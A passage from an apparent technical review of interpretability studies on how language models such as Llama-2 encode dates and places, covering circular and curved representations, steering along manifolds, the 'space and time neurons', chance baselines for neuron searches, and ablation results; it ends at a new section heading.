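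Gemma's activations for years also formed a rippled curve. Because Gemma receives numbers digit by digit, its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 were similar, which had not been predicted.

To test the decoding bound, they fitted unpenalised probes to the word vectors of 60 years drawn at random from 1900 to 2020. As they added components, the error on those 60 years fell about as fast as the theory predicts. The error on the remaining years peaked sharply when there were as many components as training years, and a ridge penalty removed the peak.

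The check on geography is weaker. For the 48 contiguous US states, they calculated the components expected if association depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The leading ones among those components vary slowly across the country, and similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B. They compared the patterns by eye and chose the theory's two constants the same way. They left out Gemma's first component because it mainly marked states whose names have two tokens.

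All these states belong to one country, but Gurnee and Tegmark's world places span more than 200 countries and territories. If two Italian towns occur together more often than an Italian and a Slovenian town the same distance apart, the symmetry breaks at the border. The Llama-2-7B probe's weak ordering of places within countries suggests that borders have this effect. The theory is therefore better supported for dates than for places.

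### The circle without its own counts

The month circle can form without information from sentences that mention two months. Karkada and colleagues set the entries of M for every pair of months to zero, as if months occurred together no more often than chance predicts, and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered matrix. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the products of their vectors came close to the original values of the deleted entries.

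The missing information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach" and "hurricane". In the researchers' model of this effect, each word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) · (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is highest at 0. Averaging over the year makes the association between two words depend only on the difference between their favourite times, so the symmetry follows from the model and is no longer an assumption. The largest eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, whereas the deletion affects only 144 entries. With enough seasonal words, deleting those entries hardly changes the leading components.

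Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which are not seasonal, were not.

Geography may work the same way, since Barenholtz found that ordinary words such as "learnt" correlate with longitude in GloVe. If so, training on text would produce a map as robustly as it produces the circle of months.

### Circular features and representation manifolds

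Researchers had found the circles in language models before this theory existed. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues, including Gurnee and Tegmark, used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn a long list of directions and rebuild each activation from a few of them. They grouped similar directions and examined the activations within each group. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months.

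They call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal position restricts its vertical position to two values. They give latitude and longitude as an example of a feature that might split into two independent ones.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, proposed a more general description. If each value of a quantity corresponds to exactly one direction in activation space, and the direction changes continuously with the value, then the directions form a shape with the same connections as the quantity, so that a stretch of time becomes a curve and a yearly cycle becomes a loop. This shape, called a representation manifold, may bend through many dimensions. Modell and colleagues added a third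 dimension to the flat plots of days and months in Mistral 7B and found that the circles weave up and down, as the theory of waves predicts.

GPT-2's representations of years also formed a curve. Modell and colleagues measured each year's position along it by stepping from neighbour to neighbour, starting at 1900. The positions had a Spearman correlation of more than 0.99 with chronological order.

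They also suggest why a curve could be useful. If the years lay on a straight line, every weighted sum of the activation would rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant over time, so none could be high for the 1960s and low both before and after. If the vectors also have a component that follows the square of the year, a weighted sum can peak in 1965. Since neurons take weighted sums of the residual stream, a curve gives them more functions of the year to use. This explanation is compatible with the one from word counts, because training may preserve a curve that comes from the text's statistics if later layers can use it.

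Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar questions about months, they answered 125 and 143 of 144 correctly. The researchers fitted a probe whose two outputs were the cosine and sine of a day's angle on the circle. They then moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In early layers, this shifted the scores towards the new day's answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did.

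The circle therefore carries the information about the day that the model uses, but the model doesn't necessarily calculate by moving around the circle. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B arranges months in a circle but answers "six months after August" by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days.

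### Steering along the curve

If a representation is curved, the straight line between two of its points passes through activations that the model never produces. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer, such as Wednesday, they averaged the layer-28 activations over all the questions with that answer, then drew a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the model's activation with successive points along the curve or along a straight line.

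Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single day.

The researchers also measured how far apart the model's output probabilities lie for different answers. Distances along the activation curve matched these measurements much better than straight-line distances did.

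| Quantity | Correlation along the curve | Correlation along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Of these, ages are most like dates because they run from low to high without wrapping around, and the straight line does worst on them.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found the same problem in a model whose predictions followed a bell curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predicted distribution much too wide by the time its mean reached 500. Steering along the curved representation moved the mean and kept the width.

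However, a smooth curve through known points doesn't show that the points in between represent anything in the model. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

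With prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway around the circle to the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle's plane, taken from the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the hour, but not as a position between two days on the circle.

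The smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues saw also depend on the layer. When Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and then switched quickly to the next. At layer 28, near the end of the network, the output changed gradually. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

Days of the week are discrete, so years and places may well behave differently, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous quantities for future work. But the same doubt applies to maps, because separate representations of countries, arranged with neighbours close together, could look like a continuous surface once a researcher has fitted one through them.

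### Curves in Llama-2's activations

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, searched for curves in Llama-2-7B itself, using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. In an ordinary probe, the researcher decides what to predict. Modell's method also learns the target. For a work with release date z and activation x, it chooses a function f, weights w and a constant b that minimise

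Σ (f(z) − w·x − b)²

with penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. It also requires f to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, because otherwise f = 0 would be a perfect solution. After finding the most predictable function, the method looks for the next one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. A second regression then finds the direction in which the activations vary with each function. Together, the functions and directions describe the manifold.

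For 29,503 songs, films and books, the function of the release date that a linear probe could predict best was almost exactly the date itself, at every layer. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore chose a target close to the best possible one for a single direction. But a linear probe could also decode several other functions of the date, so the model's representations of the dates do not lie only on a straight line.

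For 17,381 places in the United States, a probe could predict three functions of location from Llama-2's activations much better than the rest. The most predictable was neither latitude nor longitude, so the coordinates people would normally choose are not the ones that the activations represent most clearly.

Modell then recombined the functions so that each was close to zero over most of its range. Five functions of time separated the decades, with R² between 0.34 and 0.44, and many of the 32 functions of location singled out individual states. These functions resemble labels for decades and states, but slow waves can also add up to a bump over one decade, and the recombination was designed to find bumps. A set of waves and a set of labels for small regions are interchangeable for a linear probe, because weighted sums of one can approximate the other.

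The two accounts differ in how predictable the functions should be. If the state labels were equally strong and had nothing in common, C would be zero at every distance except 0. All the waves would then have the same size, and slow functions of location would be no easier to predict than fast ones. Three functions stood out, so unrelated state labels are an unlikely explanation, which agrees with the results of leaving out whole countries and states.

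Modell also steered along the time curve. Each prompt named one of 1,400 works and left the model to complete its release year. Modell added a large multiple of the curve's vector for a target year to the activation at the title's last token, one layer at a time. The predicted years moved towards the target, most strongly at layers 8 and 14, and the effect had vanished by layer 20. The model remained about as likely as before to complete the prompt with a year, except for targets in the 1950s.

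This is direct evidence that Llama-2-7B uses date information that a probe can find, at least when the prompt asks for a date. Modell did not compare the curve with a straight year direction, so this doesn't show that the bends matter. Success also varied considerably with the target year.

Feuerstein and colleagues found a possible sign of curvature in text embeddings from commercial models. A time axis built from a few days of news correctly ordered the dates between those days but failed on dates outside them. Axes built close to the target dates worked better than one axis for the whole period. A line between two points on a curve would behave this way, because it stays close to the curve only near those points. Feuerstein and colleagues attribute the failure to changes in what the news was about, but their data fit both explanations.

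### Longitude's break and the globe

Longitude is a loop, but the scale from −180 to 180 cuts it in the Pacific. With x equal to the longitude divided by 180, the worked example applies exactly to a probe for longitude. A probe with one frequency would place Fiji, at about 178° east, at 4° east, near London's meridian. With five frequencies, it would still place Fiji at only 20° east. Few places lie near the break, so such errors lower R² only slightly. This gap also makes real longitudes more like a timeline with two ends, which a probe can fit more easily than a loop with evenly spread places.

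The break disappears if the target is a point on a globe. For latitude φ and longitude λ, that point is

(cos φ · cos λ, cos φ · sin λ, sin φ)

*CartoVec* (2026), a network that turns coordinates into vectors for other programs, uses this formula because it gives nearly the same values to longitudes just either side of the break. It also adds 120 sines and cosines of different frequencies to help the network distinguish nearby places. These waves are built in by hand, but word vectors acquire the same kind from text.

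*There is a globe in your LLM* trained a probe to predict these three coordinates. The aim was to find out whether models use a globe, which would be more convenient than a flat map for working out distances, but the probe's success cannot show whether they do.

The globe probe rules out the possibility that the activations encode location only as a straight axis for latitude and another for longitude. The cosine of longitude is high in London and low in both Alaska and Japan, and no weighted sum of latitude and longitude follows that pattern. The activations must contain more than these two axes, but waves, regional labels or an actual globe would each be enough to explain the probe's success. If the activations did contain a globe, a linear probe for latitude on a flat map would still score very well, because the sine of latitude alone predicts latitude with an R² of 0.99.

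A model's representation of city locations may have no true shape. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026), which trained models on geometric problems about cities, began with a globe and switched to a flat map. It argues that neither shape has priority, because a network starts from random vectors for the cities and builds its own arrangement. It also gives cleaner linear probing as a reason for choosing the flat map.

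Feuerstein and colleagues looked for the loop by dividing the world's cities into three stretches and using a Google embedding model to order the cities in each from west to east. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect order) was 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.45 from Budapest to Tokyo and 0.85 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They suggest the last result may reflect a circular representation, since that stretch crosses the break. But three separate arcs would give the same scores. The Pacific stretch may also be the easiest to order, because a wide ocean separates its Asian and Australian cities from the American ones, and each text named the country.

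### What "linear" still means

Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that Llama-2 represents space and time linearly holds in the sense that a weighted sum of the model's activations gives approximate coordinates and dates, which is what their probes measured. Engels and colleagues use "linear" in a broader sense that also allows curves. They call their circles linear because each lies in a flat subspace with few dimensions, but also nonlinear because that subspace has more than one dimension. A curved timeline can be linear in this broader sense too, and the model can add it to everything else in the residual stream.

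The evidence does not support a third meaning, in which a model has one direction for time and activations shift along it in proportion to the date. Release dates in Llama-2 come closest, because linear probes predict the date itself better than other functions of the date, but they can decode some of those other functions too. For US places, even the use of latitude and longitude as axes is the researcher's choice.

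If the model represented dates along a straight line, the weighted sums inside a neuron could only rise or fall steadily with the date. If the representation is curved, a neuron can also respond to a single decade or region, and a search for neurons aligned with the probe's direction would tend to miss such a neuron.

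## How space neurons and time neurons were found and what they respond to

Llama-2's neurons get their weights from next-token training alone, so if one tracks latitude or the release dates of films, that pattern cannot have come from a researcher's labels. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore searched the model for neurons whose weights resemble those of a trained probe.

### The search

Gurnee and Tegmark compared the latitude, longitude and date directions of their existing probes with the neurons' input and output weights, and selected the neurons with high cosine similarity.

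To see what these neurons respond to, they used each neuron's weights to take a weighted sum of the saved activation vector for each name. This sum is called the projection of the activation onto those weights. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the projections and the true coordinates or dates, separately for each type of entity. This measure doesn't require converting the projections into degrees or years.

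Gurnee and Tegmark found that the neurons were "fairly predictive feature probes". They name four in Llama-2-7B by layer and number: the time neurons L18.9387 and L19.3610, and the space neurons L20.7423 and L20.7573. All four are just past the middle of the 32 layers, where the probes' accuracy has levelled off. L19.3610 has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. The full probe on the same model and dataset has an R² of 0.788, or a correlation of about 0.89 between predicted and true dates. A single neuron's weights therefore come fairly close to the performance of the probe's 4,096 weights, which were fitted to the dates.

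The neurons were sensitive to every type of entity in the datasets, and Gurnee and Tegmark take this as further evidence that the model represents all types in the same way. The result shows that the neurons don't follow only the latitudes of cities. But neither this result nor the probes' success across types shows whether the model represents coordinates or regions.

### Reading a direction and writing to it

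A neuron whose input weights resemble the latitude direction reads something like latitude from the residual stream, whereas a neuron whose output weights resemble it adds to that direction whenever it is active, whatever the cause. For instance, a neuron that is active only for Swedish places could shift the activation toward higher latitudes without receiving any information about latitude. Many such neurons could together build a map from country labels, but only neurons with matching input weights are evidence that the model uses the map.

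A probe's weights are also a better guide to neurons that read latitude than to neurons that write it. They describe how to extract latitude from the activations, and this can differ from the direction in which the activations move as latitude changes. Suppose the residual stream had only two entries,

x₁ = latitude + 3t and x₂ = t

where t is something unrelated, such as the length of the name. Latitude is then x₁ − 3x₂, so the best probe has the weights (1, −3). A neuron that adds nothing but latitude to the stream changes only x₁, so its output weights are (1, 0). The cosine between the two is 0.32, and a search could easily rank this neuron below less relevant ones. For output weights, a better comparison would be the direction in which the activations change with latitude, which Modell estimated for Llama-2-7B with a second regression.

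Comparing neurons only with the latitude and longitude directions can also miss some. If those directions are at right angles, a neuron that follows the diagonal from south-west to north-east has a cosine of at most 0.71 with either. This could matter because the function of location that Modell could predict best for US places was neither latitude nor longitude.

### A projection is not an activation

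The correlations describe the neurons' weights. A neuron's activation also depends on the gate, so it can behave quite differently. The invented numbers below illustrate how far activations can diverge from what the weights suggest.

| Place | w_up · x | w_gate · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lagos | 1 | 3 | 2.86 |
| Rome | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo | 3 | −3 | −0.43 |

The projection onto w_up ranks the cities perfectly from south to north, but the activation ranks them from north to south. If w_gate · x were −5 for all three cities, the projection would still rank them perfectly, but the neuron would contribute almost nothing. Gurnee and Tegmark refer only to "input" weights and don't specify which of the two lists they compared.

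The saved vectors also differ slightly from a neuron's input. A neuron in layer 20 receives the residual stream after that layer's attention step has added to it and the model has rescaled it to a standard size. The rescaling can change the order of the projections because the vectors for different names have different lengths.

A projection onto the output weights is even less closely related to the neuron's activation. It measures how much the residual stream already points in the direction that the neuron writes to, and it doesn't show whether the neuron is active.

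A more direct test of what the neurons respond to would be to record their activations after gating for the same names and correlate those with latitude or date. Gurnee and Tegmark did pin these activations to fixed values or set them to zero, but they measured the effect on the model's output.

### How close a match chance would produce

Llama-2-7B has 352,256 neurons (32 × 11,008), so some will resemble any given direction by chance. If the neurons' weights were random, the best match would usually have a cosine of about 0.075, which is about 4.8 times the typical size of a random cosine, 1/64. If the search covers all three lists of weights in each neuron, the figure rises to about 0.08.

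A cosine of 0.3 would be far above the level expected by chance, and a cosine of 0.1 would be only slightly above it. Gurnee and Tegmark do not report their neurons' cosines, so their paper does not show how far the matches exceed chance.

The baseline of 0.08 is probably also too low, because trained weights are not random. Training tends to concentrate weights in the directions that the model uses most, and a probe fitted to the model's activations may favour some of the same directions. If the probe's and the neurons' weights all lay within the same 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, the best accidental match would have a cosine of about 0.15. A fairer baseline would be the best cosine between any of the model's real neurons and a probe fitted to a meaningless target, such as a random number assigned to each country.

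The correlations need a baseline of their own. A projection onto random weights picks up a little of everything that varies among the activations, including the date. If the date accounts for a share s of the total variance in the activations, and the rest is spread over many directions, then the highest correlation r among 352,256 random neurons should be roughly

r² = 23s / (1 − s + 23s)

where 23 is 4.8 squared. If the date accounts for 1% of the variance, the best random neuron has a correlation of about 0.43. At 4%, the correlation is 0.70, and it takes about 6% to reach the 0.77 of L19.3610.

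We don't know how much of the variance in the activations release dates account for. For historical figures, Barenholtz found that the century of death accounts for less than 4% of the variance in Llama-2-7B's activations. If release dates are similar, a correlation of 0.77 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but by a much smaller margin than the 4,096 dimensions might suggest. The margin would be even smaller if a few directions dominate the activations, because some random neurons would then happen to avoid most of the unrelated variation.

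An untrained copy of Llama-2 would provide this baseline without any such assumptions, because its neurons really are random weight vectors. One would repeat the entire search on that copy and compare its best neuron with L19.3610. Beckmann and colleagues ran this kind of control for their Manhattan probe, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not run one.

### What a high correlation can conceal

Even a correlation far above chance does not mean that a neuron follows the date from year to year. Consider a neuron whose projection has one value for the most recent works and another for all the rest. If the recent works make up a share p of the dataset, the Spearman correlation with the release date is

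√(3p(1 − p))

A neuron that only separated the newer half of songs, films and books from the older half would have a correlation of 0.87, higher than that of L19.3610. If it only separated the most recent 27% from the rest, the correlation would be 0.77.

About 30% of the world places are in the Americas. By the same formula, a neuron that responded equally to all of those places and to no others would have a correlation of about 0.79 with longitude (positive or negative, depending on the sign of its weights). Its response would still not show that Boston is east of Chicago or that Berlin is east of London.

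Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the projections against the true values. A neuron that only switched on or off would appear there as two flat bands. A neuron that responded to several overlapping regions or periods, with some random variation, would be much harder to distinguish from one that follows a coordinate. Gurnee and Tegmark's ablations suggest that L20.7423 may be closer to a region neuron, since setting it to zero often made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe".

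### Upper and lower bounds

Gurnee and Tegmark treat a probe's accuracy as an approximate upper bound on how well the model represents location or date, because a probe has thousands of weights fitted to the correct answers. The best single neuron gives a lower bound, because it probably captures only part of the feature.

The upper bound is approximate because a probe can miss information. The original probe on Llama-2-7B, for example, missed information about positions inside countries. The bound therefore applies to a linear formula fitted by a particular method at a particular token.

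The best argument for the lower bound is that selecting a neuron involves far less fitting than training a probe. Picking one neuron out of 352,256 takes about 18 bits of information, much too little to memorise the positions of thousands of places. If a neuron chosen this way orders many unfamiliar names correctly, the ordering must come from the model and not from the selection.

The neuron's accuracy is a lower bound on how well the date can be decoded from the activations, because the neuron's weights are themselves a decoder. The probe already decodes the date with a higher score. The dispute, however, is over whether the model represents latitude as a coordinate, and the neuron's accuracy gives no lower bound for that claim. A neuron that responds to places in the Americas, for example, correlates strongly with longitude even in a model that has no longitude direction.

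The neurons are also not independent of the probe, because Gurnee and Tegmark used the probe to choose them. The search returns neurons that resemble the probe, whatever the probe has learned. If the probe predicts latitude by combining regional features, the neurons closest to it are likely to respond to some of those features. This problem is different from overfitting, and the correlations would probably be about as high on new names.

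The earlier example of a model with only three features, one each for Kenya, Italy and Norway, shows how this happens. The best latitude probe gives the features the weights −1, 42 and 64. Suppose the model also has a neuron that reads the Norway feature and nothing else. The cosine between its input weights and the probe direction is

64 / √(1² + 42² + 64²) = 0.84

so the search would select it. Its projection is 1 for Oslo and Narvik and 0 for the other four cities, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with latitude. By the criteria of the search, it would be an excellent space neuron in a model that contains no latitude.

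The real dataset has many more countries. If the probe weighted 273 separate country features equally, a neuron for one country would have a cosine of about 0.06 with the probe, less than the best accidental match. A neuron that read fifty of the features equally, all with the same sign in the probe, would have a cosine of 0.43. If the model has such features instead of coordinates, the search should find neurons for broad regions such as the Americas or the tropics, and these are also the neurons that correlate best with latitude or longitude.

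### Controls the neurons have not had

Barenholtz's tests of the probes could distinguish such neurons from neurons that follow a coordinate, but Barenholtz did not apply them to neurons. No published study seems to have run country or century controls on the space and time neurons. These controls would require little work, because Gurnee and Tegmark released their data and code.

One could run the country control by subtracting each country's average from both the neuron's activations and the true latitudes, then correlating what remains. The correlation would drop to about zero for an Americas neuron, while a neuron that follows latitude would keep some of it. As with the probes, one would need to compare the result with what a blurred map would produce.

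A neuron also allows a better test across continents than a probe, because its weights need no fitting and so cannot be biased toward features of the continents used for fitting. One could select neurons with a probe fitted only to Europe, then check whether their activations also change steadily from south to north in Africa and South America. The result would depend much less on the probe, because European labels alone could not make a neuron's activations follow the south-to-north order of places in Africa. Time neurons could similarly be selected on works from 1950 to 1985 and tested on later ones.

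### Neurons for single places and whole regions

In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons that correspond to places in models trained on images as well as text. Gurnee and Tegmark compare their own findings with these, but the comparison does not help show that a model represents coordinates, because a neuron that responds to one place or region identifies it without encoding its position.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for "entity cells" in language models, meaning single neurons tied to one person, place or thing. It matches dozens of locations with one neuron each, all in the first few layers. Boston, for example, is matched with neuron 18601 in layer 3. The study marks some matches as trustworthy, including those for Australia and Boston, and others as not trustworthy, including those for China and Chicago.

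"Japan" and "Empire of Japan" share a neuron, number 7726 in layer 1. The neuron may respond to the country under both names, or only to the word "Japan", which occurs in both. Either way, a probe could construct a map from labels like this one. A search for neurons similar to a latitude probe would usually miss it, because a single country contributes little to the probe's direction.

### A search without a probe

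Selecting neurons by how they respond to different inputs avoids the need for a probe. *The Other Mind* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) did this with years written as numbers, in ten open models from two newer families, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The models had 1 to 72 billion parameters.

The inputs were the thousand years from 1525 to 2524, each in two versions. One had the form "Year: 1-8-7-4" and the other "Number: 1-8-7-4". Li and colleagues recorded the activation of every feed-forward neuron at the last token, so unlike Gurnee and Tegmark they measured what the neurons put out. They called a neuron "temporal-preferential" if it met three conditions:

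- its average activation was higher for years than for numbers by more than two standard deviations;
- the difference was statistically significant at p < 0.0001, after a correction for the number of neurons tested;
- the activation was higher in the year version for more than 95% of the thousand values.

Typically, 0.67% to 1.71% of a model's neurons passed, most of them in the middle and later layers. In a model the size of Llama-2-7B, that would be about 2,400 to 6,000 neurons.

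The comparison with plain numbers is a useful control because it excludes neurons that respond equally to years and other numbers. The year directions in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* would probably have failed such a test.

However, none of the three conditions requires a neuron to distinguish one year from another, so a neuron that responded to the word "Year" and ignored the digits would meet them all. Li and colleagues then looked for a timeline by averaging the activations of the 1,000 neurons with the largest preference for years. In several models, the average was lowest around a particular year and rose for years further before or after it, most clearly in the largest models.

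They then fitted the activations in each layer with

activation = α · log(|2025 − year|) + β

separately for past and future years. On a logarithmic scale, the step from 1 year ago to 10 years ago is as large as the step from 10 to 100, so the formula gives recent years much more room than distant ones. The best fit reported for Qwen2.5-72B was in layer 71, with an R² of 0.756 for past years.

This R² is weaker evidence for a logarithmic code than it seems. An activation that changed in a straight line from 1525 to 2024 would have an R² of 0.77 with the same formula, because the logarithm and the straight line mostly rise together over those 500 years. Li and colleagues did not report a straight-line fit to the activations. The averaged curve is better evidence for compression, because in the larger models it is steep near the present and flatter further away. The R² also comes from the best-fitting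 layer and describes a group of neurons, so it can't be compared directly with the correlation of a single neuron such as L19.3610.

The models' answers are consistent with this. Li and colleagues asked twelve models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate the similarity of every pair of years on a scale from 0 to 1. In six of them, differences in logarithmic distance from 2025 predicted the ratings better than either differences in the logarithms of the years or the number of digits that would have to change. For Llama-3.1-70B, distance from 2025 had an R² of 0.58, against 0.49 for plain logarithms. When the prompt called the same values numbers instead of years, plain logarithms predicted the ratings better, with an R² of 0.71 against 0.49.

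The reference point is uncertain. Li and colleagues fixed it at 2025 because a fitted value would have mixed up several properties of the years. When they estimated it by finding where neighbouring years seemed least similar, they got 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

Part of the pattern may come directly from the training text. Distances between years in three text-embedding models also fitted the logarithmic distance from 2025, with R² between 0.52 and 0.64. Li and colleagues suggest that future years seem alike because texts describe few distinct events in them. This is consistent with the view that the timeline is a product of word statistics, but embedding models are themselves trained networks, so they give only indirect evidence about the text.

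### Year numbers and names

*The Other Mind* neither confirms nor contradicts the results on Llama-2's time neurons, because the inputs are different. The prompt "Year: 1-8-7-4" contains the date, whereas a neuron's response to the release date of "Stephen King's It" depends on what the model has learned about the book. The neurons that Li and colleagues found may represent how recent a written year is, while L19.3610 may respond to the style or period of a work. Nobody seems to have tested whether searching with names and searching with numbers would find the same neurons in one model.

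Some evidence suggests that models handle numerals and other cues to a period separately, at least in the earlier layers. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) used transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. In layers 4 to 7, it found general features for numerals, such as years that begin with 20, and other features that responded to the names of contemporary public figures or to language about the coronavirus pandemic. A feature in layer 14 seemed to respond to specific years, which would make it an example of a unit that peaks at one period.

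*Does Time Have Its Place?* (2025) searched Llama-2 itself without using a date probe. It compared the components the model needs to recall facts that depend on a year with those it needs for facts that do not. Two attention heads (parallel units within the attention step), one in layer 15 and one in layer 18, appeared in almost every circuit for time-dependent facts and in none for the others. Most of the feed-forward layers appeared in both kinds of circuit.

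This is not evidence against time neurons, because the search treated each feed-forward layer as a single component. A layer with 11,008 neurons can help recall every kind of fact and still contain a neuron that tracks dates. But the result suggests that much of what is specific to time in Llama-2's recall of facts lies in how the model moves information between tokens, where a search through neurons cannot find it.

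## What changes in the output when neurons or probe directions are altered

Neuron L19.3610 could track release dates even if no later layer used its output. To find out whether the neuron affects the model's predictions, a researcher has to change its activation during a run and compare the predictions with and without the change. Removing a signal tests whether the output depends on it, while setting the signal to a new value tests whether that is enough to change the output. The two tests can give different results. If ten neurons carry the same information, setting one of them to zero may change nothing, while setting the same neuron to an extreme value may change the answer.

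### Pinning a time neuron

Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2-7B the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19". Llama-2 splits numbers into single digits, so the next token gives the decade. They set neuron L19.3610 to the same activation on every token of the prompt, tried a range of values, and recorded the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. For all three works, changing only this activation could change the predicted token.

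For comparison, neurons 0 to 8 of the same layer were also pinned. The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so this is as good as a random choice. But these neurons were not matched to L19.3610 on properties such as the size of their output weights, and a neuron with larger output weights moves the residual stream further at the same pinned value, whatever it represents. The test also covers only three works.

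It is also unclear where in the prompt the neuron has its effect, because pinning it on all tokens combines two kinds of edit. Pinning it on the title could change the date that the model associates with the work, which attention would then carry to the end of the prompt, while pinning it on the final token could directly raise the scores of certain digits. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these edits, calling them input-centric and output-centric.

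The direct route seems more likely, with the neuron probably acting mainly at the token where the model chooses the digit. When Modell steered release dates by editing only the title's last token, the effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. L19.3610 adds its output at the end of layer 19, when a change at the title hardly matters. Acting at the digit would still be a form of use, but favouring some decade digits over others falls far short of a timeline on which each work has a position. Pinning the neuron only on the title's tokens would settle which route it takes.

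### The contexts that suffered most

Gurnee and Tegmark also set two space neurons and two time neurons to zero, one at a time, while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles on places and on contemporary art and entertainment. They measured the loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model assigns to the true next token. An increase of 2.1 means the probability fell to about an eighth of its original value. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which the loss rose most.

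| Neuron | Largest increase in loss | True next tokens in the ten contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Space, L20.7573 | 2.11 | seven codes for tropical climates, two digits of temperatures, one month |
| Space, L20.7423 | 1.97 | "Europe" five times, "Western", "Southern", two digits of years, the start of one name |
| Time, L18.9387 | 2.25 | nine beginnings of song or album titles, one initial |
| Time, L19.3610 | 1.08 | seven parts of titles, two digits of years, the start of one name |

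The climate codes come from the Köppen classification, in which Aw stands for tropical savanna and Am for tropical monsoon. Latitude would help a model predict them. But in six of the seven contexts, the word "tropical" comes shortly before the code, so the model could complete the code without using the place's location. L20.7573 may track latitude, which would help predict climate, or it may respond to climate vocabulary. It does not respond only to the tropics, since one of the ten contexts gives a January temperature of 26.4 °F, which is below freezing.

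All ten contexts for L20.7423 concern Europe. "Western" and "Southern" probably continue with "Europe", and the two year digits come from mentions of football tournaments. One context describes Tenerife as having the most endemic species in Europe. The island belongs to Spain but lies off the coast of Morocco, so a neuron that tracked coordinates would respond to it much as it would to north-west Africa. A simpler explanation for the list is that the neuron responds to Europe as a region.

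For L18.9387, seven of the ten contexts contain a date from 1991 to 1993, and two others mention hits by Madonna and Shania Twain from within a few years of those dates. The model had to continue a title, such as the name of the album a single came from, and the neuron may help by narrowing the choice to music of the right period. The cluster in the early 1990s suggests that the neuron's activation peaks at one period, since one might expect the worst damage at one end of the range if activation rose steadily from 1950 to 2020. However, ten contexts are too few to be sure, and the damage also depends on what later layers do with the neuron's output.

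The list for L19.3610 is the most surprising because pinning this neuron could change the decade. Only two of its ten worst contexts involve a digit of a year. The works in the list range from Porky Pig cartoons to a 2018 mixtape, and even in the worst case the correct token kept about a third of its probability. The model therefore does not necessarily depend on a neuron to write dates, even if forcing that neuron to an extreme value can shift a date.

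These lists show only the ten contexts where setting each neuron to zero hurt predictions most, and such a list could be made for any neuron. Without the average change in loss, we can't tell whether the ablation harmed predictions about places or dates in general, or whether the loss fell about as often as it rose. Gurnee and Tegmark also ablated no control neurons. A stronger test would ablate several hundred randomly chosen neurons as controls and compare the changes in loss on place names, dates and all other tokens.

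Zero may also be an unusual value for some neurons. Setting a neuron to zero is often harmless because a closed gate already produces an activation near zero. But zeroing a neuron whose activation is normally far from zero would disturb the model even where dates and places are irrelevant. Setting it to its average activation instead would avoid this.

The themes of the lists are unlikely to be accidental, however. Climate codes appear in only one neuron's list, although all four lists come from the same articles, whose many climate sections and pop singles could have filled any list. The neurons do affect different kinds of prediction, related to place and period, but the ablations don't show that they contribute a coordinate or a date.

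### Silencing units in a grid world

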